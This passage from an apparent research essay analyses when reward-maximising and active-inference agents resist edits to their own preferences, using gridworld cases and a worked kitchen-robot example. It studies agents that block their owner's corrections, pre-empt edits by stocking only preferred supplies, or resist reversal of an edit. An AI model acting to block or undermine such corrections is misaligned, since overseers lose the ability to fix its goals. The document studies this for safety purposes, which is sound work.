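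Claim 2 also requires the reward function to be uninformative, meaning that it must not help an agent that knows the current state and its own action to predict the next state. Otherwise a TI-considering agent might modify the function because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. Suppose the gardener installs cactus preferences only when she expects a drought. A robot that can read its own settings would learn the forecast from the edit, which would give it a reason to allow the edit that it must weigh against its reason to prevent it. Claim 3 doesn't need this assumption, because a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later selves would never see the later function.

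The example is especially relevant to active inference, where information has a value of its own. Everitt and colleagues consider only agents that maximise reward, and leave goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work. Epistemic value is one such objective. An active inference agent might have an interest in an edit because it expects to learn from it, even if the knowledge would never bring it closer to its preferred outcomes. The three claims therefore don't automatically apply to such an agent.

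Finally, the function must be state-based. The reward for a step may depend on the state at that step, but not on the parameters in force then. If a designer tried to protect the function by subtracting five points for every step on which the parameters differ from the original ones, the TI-ignoring agent would then have a direct reason to avoid the user, since a correction would bring the penalty even if the agent went on gathering rocks. The assumption holds for an active inference agent if C covers only things like the soil sensor's readings. It fails if the agent also observes a display of its own settings and C makes some displays more probable than others.

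Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions will often not hold completely, and treat them as a list of things to check in each case.

The claims also concern only the reward function, not the information it receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real. Neither Claim 2 nor Claim 3 rules this out. The problem also arises in active inference if C is a distribution over observations, because a robot that prefers green readings could paint the sensor.

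### Accidents and corrections

Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two kinds of current-RF agent depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Suppose the parameters are already correct and one of the parameter tiles lies on the shortest route to the diamond. A TI-considering agent will go round the tile if the detour is short enough, while a TI-ignoring agent will walk over it and may start collecting rocks. If the parameters are wrong, as they are at the start of the original example, the TI-considering agent preserves the mistake and the TI-ignoring agent lets it be corrected.

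It is hard to get the benefits of both because the agent's calculation treats an accident and a correction alike, as a change in Θ₂. They differ in whether the user intended the change, but a current-RF agent doesn't maximise the intended reward function, which would distinguish them. The same paper proposes other designs, direct learning and counterfactual reward functions, that do use information about what the user intends.

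The user in the grid is also unusually easy to avoid. The correction happens only if the agent steps on the right tile, so an agent can prevent it by taking another route. A designer who can edit the agent's memory from outside doesn't need its cooperation. A TI-considering agent could then resist only if it had some way to stop the designer, such as the lock on the fern robot's panel.

The two kinds of agent also differ in how much they must compute. A TI-ignoring agent uses a model of how the states will develop to score each possible policy by the present parameters, then picks the best. A TI-considering agent must also predict how the parameters will change and what it will do under each parameter setting. It does this by backward induction, working out the best final action for every possible state and setting, then the action before that, and so on back to the present. The TI-ignoring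 agent's method is simpler, but it optimises for a future that may never happen, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this may restrict how designers can train the agent.

Designers might also choose one kind of agent unintentionally. Of two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, SARSA learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, while Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next. Everitt and colleagues, drawing on work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong and by Eric Langlois and Everitt, suggest that some variants of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring. A team that chose between them for speed or stability might therefore also determine whether its agent avoids the user.

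## An active inference agent that compares fixed sequences of actions

The standard planning method in active inference, like Q-learning, may produce a TI-ignoring agent without the designer intending it. The agent scores complete sequences of actions with its present C, and this calculation doesn't include later changes to C.

### Open-loop planning

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, call this open-loop planning. In closed-loop planning, a later action can depend on the situation the agent has reached by then. They give the example of a short route with an obstacle in either its left or right passage. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" as separate plans. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on either side, each plan fails half the time and the route looks poor. A closed-loop planner can score "enter,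 then take whichever passage is open", which always works.

Open-loop agents usually replan after each action by looking at the result and scoring a new set of sequences. An agent that has already entered the short route will therefore see the open passage and take it. But it has to decide to enter first, and it bases that decision on plans that each fail half the time.

Nuijten and de Vries measured the effect in a maze where the goal is in one of two places. A cue reveals which one, but the agent then lands at a random location and has to choose its next move based on where it landed. It can also give up on the goal and take a safe exit worth a third as much. A standard open-loop planner, which replanned at every step, got the best outcome in 12 of 100 episodes. A recursive closed-loop planner, which predicts its own later choices, got it in 95. Another agent visited the cue every time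 but planned as though its later actions could not depend on what it found there, and it got the best outcome once.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) prove a result to the same effect in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They show that the standard scheme maximises expected reward when the agent plans a single step ahead, provided that C puts all its weight on the states with the highest reward. The guarantee does not extend to longer plans, because the total for a first action includes sequences that the agent would abandon once it saw where it had got to.

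### Why an edit leaves the scores alone

In a world that the agent can see fully, ambiguity is zero and G is the risk alone. Da Costa and colleagues write it, with a common approximation, as a sum over the steps of the plan:

G(π) ≈ Σₜ D( Q(sₜ|π), C(sₜ) )

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same C applies at every step.

Suppose the agent's model includes a variable for a coming preference edit, and one of its actions would block the edit. The edit could affect G only through C or Q, the two distributions in the formula. It doesn't affect the C in the formula, because the agent scores every future step with its current C. It doesn't affect the prediction Q, because π already contains the later actions. If the plan is "allow the edit, then make tea", the agent predicts tea, since changing its preferences does not change what happens when it pours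 hot water on tea leaves. So for any later action X, "allow, then X" and "block, then X" lead to the same predicted outcomes, and their scores differ only by what the act of blocking adds to G.

In the causal diagram for the gridworld, a TI-considering agent had a reason to protect its reward function because an arrow ran from the later reward function to the later action. The diagram for an open-loop plan has no such arrow. The agent judges the future by its present preferences and ignores its later ones, which makes it TI-ignoring. Like the TI-ignoring agent in the gridworld, it cannot represent a change in its own preferences, but the two differ slightly. The gridworld agent expects to keep choosing the best actions by its present objective, while the open-loop planner has no model of how it will choose later and gives some weight to every sequence of actions.

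This argument is an inference from the equations. Neither Da Costa and colleagues nor Nuijten and de Vries discuss preference edits.

### The tea-and-coffee example

Suppose a kitchen robot's C gives 0.9 to tea and 0.1 to coffee, and its owner is about to swap the two numbers. The robot first decides whether to allow or block the edit, then makes one drink. It always makes the drink it intends and can see which drink it made, so there is no ambiguity and nothing to learn. Blocking carries a penalty of 0.5 nats, perhaps for the effort of keeping the owner out of the kitchen.

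When an outcome is certain, its risk is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that C assigns to the outcome. That is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for tea and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 for coffee. The robot has four plans.

| Plan | Cost of first step | Risk of the drink | G | Probability at precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, make tea | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.56 |
| Allow, make coffee | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.06 |
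| Block, make tea | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.605 | 0.34 |
| Block, make coffee | 0.5 | 2.303 | 2.803 | 0.04 |

The best plan that allows the edit scores 0.105, and the best plan that blocks it scores 0.605. If the robot picks a plan at random according to these probabilities, it blocks with probability 0.34 + 0.04 = 0.38. At any precision γ the formula is

P(block) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5γ))

The drinks cancel because they contribute the same amount on both sides. The probability of blocking is 0.12 at a precision of 4, 0.018 at a precision of 8, and about one in three thousand at 16, the precision Nuijten and de Vries gave their standard planner.

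The robot gains nothing by blocking, even at a precision of 1. It sometimes blocks, but only because the softmax gives some probability to worse plans. A robot that always takes the most probable first action, as in the version that Da Costa and colleagues analyse, never blocks.

A robot that samples its plans can still block an edit by chance. If blocking and allowing the edit had the same expected free energy, the robot would block half the time, however high its precision. If it had two ways of blocking, each with an expected free energy 0.5 nats higher than allowing the edit, it would block 55 per cent of the time at a precision of 1, because the probabilities of the two ways add together. The robot would also block the edit if holding the door shut were useful for something else, such as keeping the kitchen warm. Designers who rely on this kind of indifference have to make sure that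 allowing the edit is easier than blocking it.

The effect of raising the precision depends on where the 0.5 comes from. The figures above treat it as part of G, as it would be if C made effort a little less probable than rest, so the precision multiplies it. In the earlier account of the discrete scheme by Da Costa and colleagues, the precision does not multiply the optional prior over plans. If the 0.5 came from such a prior, for instance from a habit of leaving doors open, the robot would block 38 per cent of the time at any precision.

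### What the agent does after the edit

Suppose the robot allows the edit, expecting to make tea. When it plans again, its C gives 0.9 to coffee, so it makes coffee nine times in ten at a precision of 1 and almost always at a precision of 8. Under the preferences it had when it allowed the edit, making coffee scores 2.303, compared with the 0.105 it had predicted and the 0.605 it could have had by blocking the edit. The robot was right about the door, the kettle and the owner, and wrong only about its own next action. Higher precision makes this error more likely.

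The robot can also do badly by its new preferences. Suppose it has to buy its supplies before the edit and can only make what it has bought. It buys tea, allows the edit, and then wants coffee but has only tea, which scores 2.303 under its new preferences. The robot had all the information it needed to buy coffee, but no plan on its list included the change in what it would want after the edit. An edit can therefore take a while to have its full effect, because the agent was preparing for its old goals beforehand.

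An agent that instead carried out its whole sequence before planning again would make the tea as planned, and the edit would affect only its next plan.

The robot does not defend its new preferences either. If the owner regrets the change, she can restore the old numbers without resistance, because the robot again compares sequences whose drinks are already fixed. This is an advantage over the realistic chess agent, which would protect a mistaken utility function for as long as it could.

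### When the same planner resists

All this depends on "allow, then X" and "block, then X" having equally good outcomes. That can fail in several ways, and each gives an open-loop agent a reason to block an edit.

The transition model B may have learned that edited states lead to coffee. This is unlikely if each plan specifies the drink, because the robot will learn from experience that making tea produces tea whatever its preferences are. But plans often leave out such details. Da Costa and colleagues describe hierarchical models in which a slow upper level sets the context for faster decisions below. If the robot's upper level decides only whether to take a drinks break, and a lower level picks the drink using whatever C is installed, the upper level models the drink as an outcome of the break and can learn that breaks after an edit end in coffee.

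It may learn this quickly. Active inference agents commonly learn transitions by counting how often one state follows another. Suppose the robot starts with one imaginary count each for tea and coffee after an edit, and so thinks them equally likely. The risk of allowing the edit is then 0.511, below the 0.605 for blocking. One edited break that ends in coffee raises the probability of coffee to two thirds and the risk to 0.934. Some versions of G, including the one in *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), also subtract the amount the agent expects to learn about its transitions from a plan. Here that amount is 0.137 nats, which lowers the score for allowing to 0.797. This is still above the score for blocking, so blocking is now the better choice.

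The robot must also have its tea preferences back, because straight after the edit it wants coffee, and a record of edited breaks ending in coffee would count in favour of the edit. An owner who tries out an edit, watches what happens and then reverts it would create the right conditions without knowing it. The robot would then have the motive described in the goal-preservation argument. It would still have no model of its own future choices, but it would have learned their results as a fact about the world.

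C may also cover the agent's own settings, which the gridworld claims exclude by requiring a state-based reward function. Suppose the robot has a display that shows which preferences are installed, and C gives a probability of 0.8 to the present display and 0.2 to the edited one. Allowing the edit now scores 0.105 + 1.609 = 1.714, and blocking it scores 0.605 + 0.223 = 0.828. At a precision of 1 the robot blocks 71 per cent of the time, and more often at higher precision. The preference for the present display outweighs the penalty for blocking once C gives that display a probability above about 0.62. The edit can also affect outcomes if other people read the display and react to it, which the gridworld's privacy assumption rules out.

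A designer can introduce a preference of this kind by accident. Da Costa and colleagues allow C to range over hidden states instead of observations, and the variable that represents the edit is a hidden state. A designer who specifies preferences over every state has to include this one. Even a seemingly neutral 50/50 split makes the robot prefer uncertainty about the edit, because risk measures how far the predicted distribution is from the preferred one. This variable adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the risk if the robot is certain that the edit will happen or certain that it won't, and nothing if it thinks the chances are even. The robot would therefore rather leave the door open for an owner who may or may not turn up than shut it and be certain that the edit won't happen.

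Finally, the editing procedure may itself produce something that the agent wants to avoid. Suppose the owner has to unplug the robot for an hour to change its preferences, and C gives a probability of 0.95 to a charged battery and 0.05 to a flat one. Allowing the edit now carries an extra penalty of ln 19 = 2.944 nats, and at a precision of 1 the robot blocks it 92 per cent of the time. The robot would resist just as hard if the owner unplugged it and typed the same preferences back in. The owner can therefore test whether the robot is avoiding the procedure by offering it an edit that changes nothing. If the robot still blocks the edit, the owner should look at the procedure, and leaving the robot plugged in might solve the problem.

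### Agents that have to infer their own actions

So far, the robot has known which actions it has taken. In some versions of active inference, the agent keeps no record of its actions and infers them from its observations, on the theory that animals infer their own movements this way. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares these agents with "action-aware" agents, which do keep a record. For an action-unaware agent, each plan covers the whole episode, including the steps already taken. The probability of a plan depends on its G and on its variational free energy, which is low when the plan explains past observations well.

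This doesn't affect the robot's decision about the edit, because there are no earlier actions to infer and every sequence still specifies the drink. Afterwards, an action-unaware robot has to infer whether it allowed the edit. If it can see a display of its settings, the sequences that began with blocking fit the display badly and lose probability. Without a display, it may not be able to tell. In either case it makes the drink with the installed C, because the softmax uses those numbers whether or not the robot believes that anyone has changed them.

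However, because the robot is unaware of its actions, it could come to believe falsely that making tea fails after an edit. If it sees coffee and wrongly infers that it had been making tea, it will count this as evidence about the effects of making tea in the edited state. Once its old preferences are restored, it would have a reason to block the next edit, even though its plans specify the drink. The simulations suggest that such errors need not last. In a small T-shaped maze, ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents learned the effects of their actions over 100 episodes, and both kinds ended up with nearly identical transition models. The action-aware agents reached the goal consistently from episode 33 and the action-unaware ones from episode 36. The simulations did not include preference edits, though, and an agent that seldom visited an edited state would get far less data about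 it.

Unfamiliarity could count against an edit in another way. In a larger grid, both kinds of agent gave extra probability to plans whose consequences they could predict confidently, because such plans had lower variational free energy even before the first move. An agent that has seldom been edited will predict the consequences of an edit poorly, so plans that allow one could lose probability even if the change makes no difference under C. G may have the opposite effect, since it is lower for plans that would teach the agent about unfamiliar transitions, and a vague prediction can carry less risk than a confident prediction of something bad. In the same grid, a low G sometimes outweighed variational free energy and made failing plans more probable than successful ones. Which effect would be stronger for an edit depends on how much the agent has already learned about edited states.

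## An active inference agent that predicts its own later choices

The kitchen robot let its owner in because every plan on its list already specified the drink. Active inference also has a planner that leaves the later choice open and predicts it. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) takes the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it means having beliefs about beliefs, one's own or someone else's. An ordinary active inference agent predicts what would happen if it took an action, while a sophisticated one also predicts what it would then believe and what it would do next as a result.

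### A tree of future beliefs

The agent starts from its present beliefs and considers one action. It predicts the observations that might follow, and for each of them it updates its beliefs as though the observation had already arrived. From each set of updated beliefs it considers every possible next action in the same way, until it reaches its planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. Then it works backwards. At each point in the tree it turns the scores of the available actions into probabilities with a softmax, averages the scores using those probabilities, and adds the average to the score of the action before. With *u* for an action and a prime for the next step,

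G(o, u) = risk and ambiguity of the next step + Σ Q(o′|u) Q(u′|o′) G(o′, u′)

The sum runs over the next observations o′ and the next actions u′. Q(u′|o′) is the agent's prediction of its own choice after seeing o′, and it equals the softmax of −G(o′, u′).

Friston and colleagues tried this on a simulated rat in a maze with three arms. Either the left or the right arm holds a reward, the other gives a foot-shock, and a cue in the lower arm shows which is which with 95 per cent accuracy. The rat has two moves in each trial. A rat that looked two moves ahead went confidently to the cue and then to the reward. By trial 16 it had learned that the reward was always on the left, and it stopped checking the cue. A rat that looked only one move ahead also visited the cue, for the information alone. Friston and colleagues then made the cue mildly unpleasant, by one nat. The rat that planned two moves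 still went to it, but the other stayed in the middle of the maze and learned nothing.

Blocking an edit is like visiting the unpleasant cue because the penalty comes before any benefit. The kitchen robot incurs a penalty of 0.5 nats for keeping its owner out, and any benefit comes later, with the drink. A robot that looks only one step ahead counts only the penalty, so it has no reason to block, whatever it knows about edits.

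Looking further ahead is practical, at least in small worlds. In an eight-by-eight maze with five possible moves, a four-step search has about ten billion paths. The rat evaluated several hundred of them in a few hundred milliseconds, because it abandoned any branch whose action or outcome had a predicted probability below 1/16. It needed all four steps, since rats with shorter horizons got stuck behind a barrier near the goal. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) grows a search tree gradually and compares two ways of adding up the scores. Passing expected free energy from the tips of the tree back to its root corresponds to sophisticated inference, and passing it forwards corresponds to the ordinary scheme. The backward pass allows a prediction about a later choice to change the score of an earlier action.

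When an agent's objective stays fixed, backward induction finds a Bellman optimal policy, which earns at least as much expected reward as any other from every state at every time. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the recursive scheme coincides with backward induction over any finite horizon. The proof requires C to put all its weight on the most rewarding states, as does their one-step guarantee for the ordinary scheme. It also requires the agent to know how its actions change the world and to expect that it will always take the action with the lowest G.

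### Changed beliefs, unchanged preferences

The same C enters the recursion at every depth of the tree. Friston and colleagues write C as a cost for each state, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent prefers that state to have, with no index for time or for anything that might alter C. The agent therefore expects its later self to have the same goals, though it expects that self to know more.

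Suppose the kitchen robot's hidden state includes a variable for the installed preferences, and a display shows its value. The robot predicts that if it allows the edit, the display will read "coffee". It updates its predicted beliefs to match, then predicts its choice of drink by scoring tea and coffee under the C it has today. It therefore expects to make tea, and its scores for allowing and blocking the edit match those of the robot that compares fixed sequences. It is still a TI-ignoring agent, even though it foresees the edit and its own knowledge of it.

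Economists who study changing tastes call a person "sophisticated" if they foresee that their later self will want something different. Despite the shared term, sophisticated inference, as published, does not include that kind of foresight.

A schedule of intermediate goals, like the one Torresan and colleagues gave some of their agents, does not supply it either. A recursive planner could look up the goal for each step as its search reached that step, but the schedule doesn't depend on what an owner does or on what the agent does to stop her.

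### Letting the edited preferences choose

A small alteration to the recursion adds the missing foresight. The agent goes on scoring every outcome by its present C, but it predicts each later action from whatever preferences will be in force at that point in the tree:

G(o, u | C) = risk and ambiguity of the next step under C + Σ Q(o′|u) Q(u′|o′) G(o′, u′ | C)

Q(u′|o′) = softmax( −γ G(o′, u′ | C′) )

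C′ is the preference distribution that applies after o′. In the published recursion, C′ always equals C. The altered version and all the figures that follow from it are new calculations for the invented kitchen robot, not published results.

The altered agent is TI-considering, like the gridworld agent that walked round the user, and has the same extra work to do, which is roughly double on the same tree when there are two possible preference distributions. It also has to prune branches carefully. If a robot that strongly prefers tea used its present C to predict its later choice, it would give coffee a very low probability. If it then pruned unlikely branches, it would lose the one that shows what the edit does.

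*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner with a very similar structure, for an agent that shares its world with another agent. The planner predicts the other agent's actions with a softmax over scores that use the other agent's preferences, then evaluates the results by the planning agent's own preferences. The altered recursion does the same with the agent's later self in place of the other agent.

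They tested the planner on a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents had to swap opposite corners, and a collision would leave both permanently stuck. Two ordinary sophisticated agents each took the direct route and collided in the central square. When one of them had the new planner, it predicted the other's move and took a route around it, although its preferences did not include avoiding collisions. In another task, both agents knew where one apple was. The agent with the planner left that apple to the other and, with probability 0.95, set off towards a square that might hold a second one.

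An active inference agent can therefore use predictions about an agent with different preferences to satisfy its own. However, Pitliya and colleagues gave the planner the other agent's preferences, and they left statistics over many runs and tasks with conflicting goals to later work. An edit creates such a conflict, since the robot that prefers tea and the robot it will become have opposite preferences. Unlike the agents in the grid tasks, these two never act side by side. The later robot takes over the body, so the present one can influence it only before the edit.

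A theorem about Bellman equations helps explain what the present robot loses. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, show when an agent can calculate the value of a plan step by step. The future must depend on the past only through some summary, the total return must build up one step at a time, and the method of averaging over uncertainty must be compatible with both. Under these conditions, they derive a recursion for the value of any fixed rule for acting. With one further condition, they also derive an equation for the best rule. They describe sophisticated inference as supplying the "time-consistent continuation structure" that the recursion needs.

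The recursion for a fixed rule still works for a robot that expects an edit. The state can include the installed preferences, and the present robot takes the later robot's behaviour as a given rule. The equation for the best rule and the optimality proof of Da Costa and colleagues don't apply, because both assume that the agent can take the best action at every step, and the present robot doesn't control the steps after the edit. By the robot's present standards, its predicted future is worse than the best one available, and blocking the edit recovers the difference.

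### How much the robot would pay

In the altered recursion, the robot predicts that it will make coffee if it allows the edit, and it scores that outcome using its present preferences, C.

| Robot | Allow | Block | Probability of blocking at precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published recursion | 0.105 | 0.605 | 0.38 |
| Altered recursion, later self always takes its best option | 2.303 | 0.605 | 0.85 |
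| Altered recursion, later self samples at precision 1 | 2.083 | 0.825 | 0.78 |

The last row is lower because a later self that samples its actions makes the wrong drink one time in ten under either set of preferences, which brings the two scores closer together. If the later self takes its best option, raising the present robot's precision to 4 makes it block the edit 99.9 per cent of the time.

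Leaving out any penalty for blocking, allowing the edit is worse by 2.303 − 0.105 = 2.197 nats. This is ln 9, because C gives tea a probability of 0.9 and coffee 0.1. A robot with high precision blocks the edit whenever the penalty for blocking is smaller than that. Friston and colleagues interpret differences in nats as odds, and treat three nats, or about twenty to one, as a strong preference. By that measure, the robot's nine-to-one preference over a single drink is moderate.

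The incentive to block the edit grows with every further drink that the robot plans for. The recursion adds up the scores of all the steps without discounting later ones, so *n* drinks after the edit contribute *n* ln 9. Over ten drinks that is 22 nats, or odds of about 3.5 billion to one. A designer might try to rule out some drastic way of keeping the owner away by giving its outcome a probability of one in a million in C, but seven drinks outweigh the resulting penalty of 13.8 nats. This assumes that blocking the owner once is enough. If she came back before every drink, the robot would have to block her each time, and would do so as long as the penalty for each block was less than 2.197 nats. A robot whose planning horizon ends before the edit takes effect has no incentive to block it.

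The incentive also depends on how strongly C favors one outcome over another. Torresan and colleagues distinguish hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, from soft goals, which spread it over several. If C gives the disliked drink probability ε and the preferred drink the rest, each later drink adds ln((1 − ε)/ε) to the incentive.

| Probability ε of the disliked drink | Incentive, one drink | Incentive, five drinks | Probability of blocking, one drink |
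|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 4.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 11.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 23.0 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 34.5 | 0.998 |

In the last column, the price is still 0.5 and the precision is still 1. When ε is 0.5, the robot doesn't care which drink it makes and has no incentive to resist the edit.

Designers may have good reasons to choose hard goals. In the grid experiments of Torresan and colleagues, all ten agents with hard goals and a schedule of intermediate targets reached the final square in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals and the same kind of schedule, some agents still failed occasionally well after learning the route. Without a schedule, agents with soft goals did slightly better. These agents compared fixed sequences of actions, so hard goals would not have made them resist an edit. But an agent that predicts its own later choices would have the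 most reason to resist with hard goals and a schedule, the setting that worked best in this experiment.

Da Costa and colleagues also build C from rewards with a softmax, in which a factor β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. The incentive per drink is β times the difference in reward between tea and coffee. Their optimality proof applies in the limit as β goes to infinity, where the incentive also goes to infinity. If the penalty for blocking also comes from C, β multiplies both, so the robot blocks in the same cases, but more reliably. If the penalty comes from somewhere else, such as a prior habit of leaving doors open, a large enough β will always make the incentive outweigh it.

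### Which edits it resists, and how

A robot that always makes its favourite drink will still make tea if its owner lowers its preference for tea from 0.9 to 0.6, so its current preferences give it no reason to resist the edit.

The result changes if the later robot samples at a precision of 1. The edit then leads it to make coffee four times in ten instead of one time in ten, which raises the expected cost of the drink under the present C from 0.325 to 0.984. Blocking the edit adds a cost of 0.5, and the robot blocks it with probability 0.54. By the same reasoning, it would favor an edit that raised the preferred probability of tea to 0.99, because its later self would make fewer mistakes and the expected cost would fall to 0.127. An agent of this kind therefore has a reason to strengthen its existing preferences, much as a realistic agent that explores at random has a reason to remove the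 randomness.

The robot can also protect its goal without blocking the edit. Suppose it has to buy its supplies beforehand. The fixed-sequence version buys only tea because it overlooks that it will later want coffee. The altered version foresees this and buys only tea so that it can't make coffee. If shopping adds nothing to the score, this plan scores 0.105, which is better than the 0.605 for blocking. The owner then changes the preferences without resistance, but the robot can still make only tea. Since both versions leave the coffee jar empty, she couldn't tell from the jar which one she had.

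If an edit gets through, the robot resists changes to its new preferences just as it resisted changes to the old ones. Once its C gives 0.9 to coffee, an owner who regrets the edit faces the same 2.197 nats of resistance per drink when she tries to reverse it, whereas the fixed-sequence robot would have let her.

### When the edit is only a possibility

So far the robot has been certain that the owner will make the change if it lets her in. Suppose instead that she makes it only with probability *p*, and that blocking her carries no penalty. An agent that maximises the expected value of ln P(o|C), the ordinary expected-utility calculation, has an expected loss (the negative of that value) of 0.105 if it blocks her and 0.105 + 2.197*p* if it lets her in, so blocking is better for any *p* above zero.

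The score G also credits the robot for what it expects to learn. Suppose the display shows, before the drink, whether the edit has happened. A robot that leaves the door open expects to find something out, and the expected information gain is the entropy of the uncertain event:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If the agent shuts the door, it already knows what the display will show. Allowing the edit is therefore worse than blocking it by a margin of p ln 9 − H(p), and better when this margin is negative.

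| Chance of the edit | Extra expected cost of drinks | Information gain | Extra G from allowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.199 | −0.089 |
| 0.1 | 0.220 | 0.325 | −0.105 |
| 0.26 | 0.571 | 0.573 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

At high precision, the G-minimiser blocks only if the chance of the edit exceeds about 0.26. It is most willing to leave the door open when that chance is 0.1, because it then expects tea nine times in ten and coffee once, which matches C exactly and gives a total score of zero. Blocking would guarantee tea and score 0.105, because the robot would get less coffee than its preferences specify. The fern robot chose its ageing pump for the same reason.

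The two agents differ because the entropy of the predicted future lowers G, while an expected-utility agent ignores that entropy. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the gap closes as goals become harder, so that in the limit entropy only breaks ties between plans with equal reward. The kitchen robot follows this pattern. When C gives the disliked drink a probability ε of 0.01, the robot blocks once the chance of an edit exceeds about 0.027, and this threshold falls to about 0.0027 when ε is 0.001. For hard goals the threshold is roughly 2.7ε.

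An actual robot might not meet the conditions for this tolerance. It has to see whether the edit happened, in a way that counts as information about a hidden state. Without a display, it could find out only by noticing which drink it makes, and the recursion treats its own actions as choices, not as evidence. It would then get no credit for information and would behave like the expected-utility agent. For any tolerance to appear, the display must also be right about 93 per cent of the time or more. At 90 per cent, the expected information is too small to offset the coffee at any value of *p*, and the robot blocks every possible edit.

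The robot must also have no preference between the two readings of the display, meaning that C gives each a probability of one half. If C instead gave 0.8 to the present reading and 0.2 to the other, the threshold would fall from 0.26 to about 0.07. A penalty for blocking raises the threshold. With a penalty of 0.5 nats, the G-minimiser blocks when the chance is above about 0.54, and the expected-utility agent blocks when it is above about 0.23.

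Longer horizons remove most of the tolerance, because the robot learns only once whether the edit happened, but the wrong drink counts against the plan every time. With two drinks after the edit, the threshold falls to about 0.033, and with five it falls to about one in 22,000. The threshold would stay at 0.26 however far ahead the robot planned if it predicted the drink as an outcome and used the common approximation to G, which adds up the risk at each step as if the steps were independent. It would then treat five drinks that will all be the same as five separate gambles and count the uncertainty in the plan's favor each time.

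The pruning that keeps the tree search manageable also affects how a robot treats rare edits. With the published cut-off, the robot drops any branch with a probability below 1/16, or 0.0625. If ε is 0.001 and the chance of an edit is 0.05, allowing the edit is worse by 0.147 nats under a full search. If the robot drops the branch but still counts the information it expects from the display, allowing the edit looks better by 0.199 nats, so the robot leaves the door open. Its owner might mistake this for a willingness to accept correction until she makes edits often enough for the branch to stay in the tree.

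## An active inference agent that learns its preferences from experience

An agent's C can change through experience as well as through an owner's edits. Some active inference agents start with no goals and build up C by counting what happens to them, so their actions help determine what they will prefer next.

### Counting outcomes

The usual method treats C itself as uncertain. The agent keeps a positive number, or count, for each outcome. Together the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. On average, the preferred probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total of all the counts. Whenever outcome *o* occurs, the agent updates its count:

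c(o) ← c(o) + α

Here α is the learning rate. The agent learns its goals by the same kind of counting that the kitchen robot used to learn what happens after an edit.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with a count of 1, and α is 1. The agent starts with no preference, since each outcome has a probability of one third. If it falls into a hole once, the hole's preferred probability rises to one half. After five falls it is three quarters, and falling into a hole scores ln 6 = 1.79 nats better than an outcome the agent has never met.

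### Agents that seek holes and agents that seek frisbees

Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested such an agent on FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a frisbee. In their version, the agent starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid, with a hole and the frisbee each three moves away. It can't leave either square once it gets there. It observes its position and a score, which is positive at the frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere.

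In 15 runs, the agent had no preferences and could learn only its likelihood, the matrix A. It explored the lake without revisiting squares and took new routes in later episodes. In ten other runs, it learned its preferences, C, instead. Some agents kept falling into the hole and came to prefer it, while others kept reaching the frisbee and came to prefer that. The preferences varied by time step and were strongest for the fourth, when the agent could first reach either place.

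Whether an agent reached the frisbee or the hole first was close to chance. In a separate test, agents that had flat preferences and could not learn new ones reached the frisbee about half the time. The hole was just as useful to them, because finding either one reveals where the other is.

In the last set of ten runs, the agents learned both A and C. They explored at first, then went straight to the hole after five trials. However, the paper also describes them as preferring safe squares for three steps and then the goal, so it is unclear which outcome they favoured.

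Sajid, Ball and colleagues consider an agent that seeks holes successful by the standards of active inference, because it maintains a consistent pattern of behaviour. They acknowledge that this behaviour would be undesirable if a designer had a particular reward function in mind.

A simple calculation shows how an early accident can become a lasting goal. Suppose an agent knows the way to both places and chooses between them once per episode. Its counts are *h* for the hole and *f* for the frisbee, both starting at 1. At precision γ, the softmax gives

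P(hole) = h^γ / (h^γ + f^γ)

At a precision of 1, this is Pólya's urn, a problem in probability in which one draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The long-run share of falls is equally likely to be any value from none to all. At any precision above 1, the agent eventually settles on one outcome for good. If its first episode ends in the hole, the chance that it never chooses the frisbee is 54 per cent at a precision of 2 and 92 per cent at a precision of 4.

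### Small patches and grey walls

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, applied the count rule to agents that use neural networks, in a method they called Pepper. They first trained each agent's model of the world, then froze it and let only the preferences (C) change, so any later change in behaviour came from the preferences. The agent added to its counts after each episode.

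On a larger frozen lake whose map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over hidden states stayed in a small area. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they came to prefer two locations and went to whichever was closer to where they started. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

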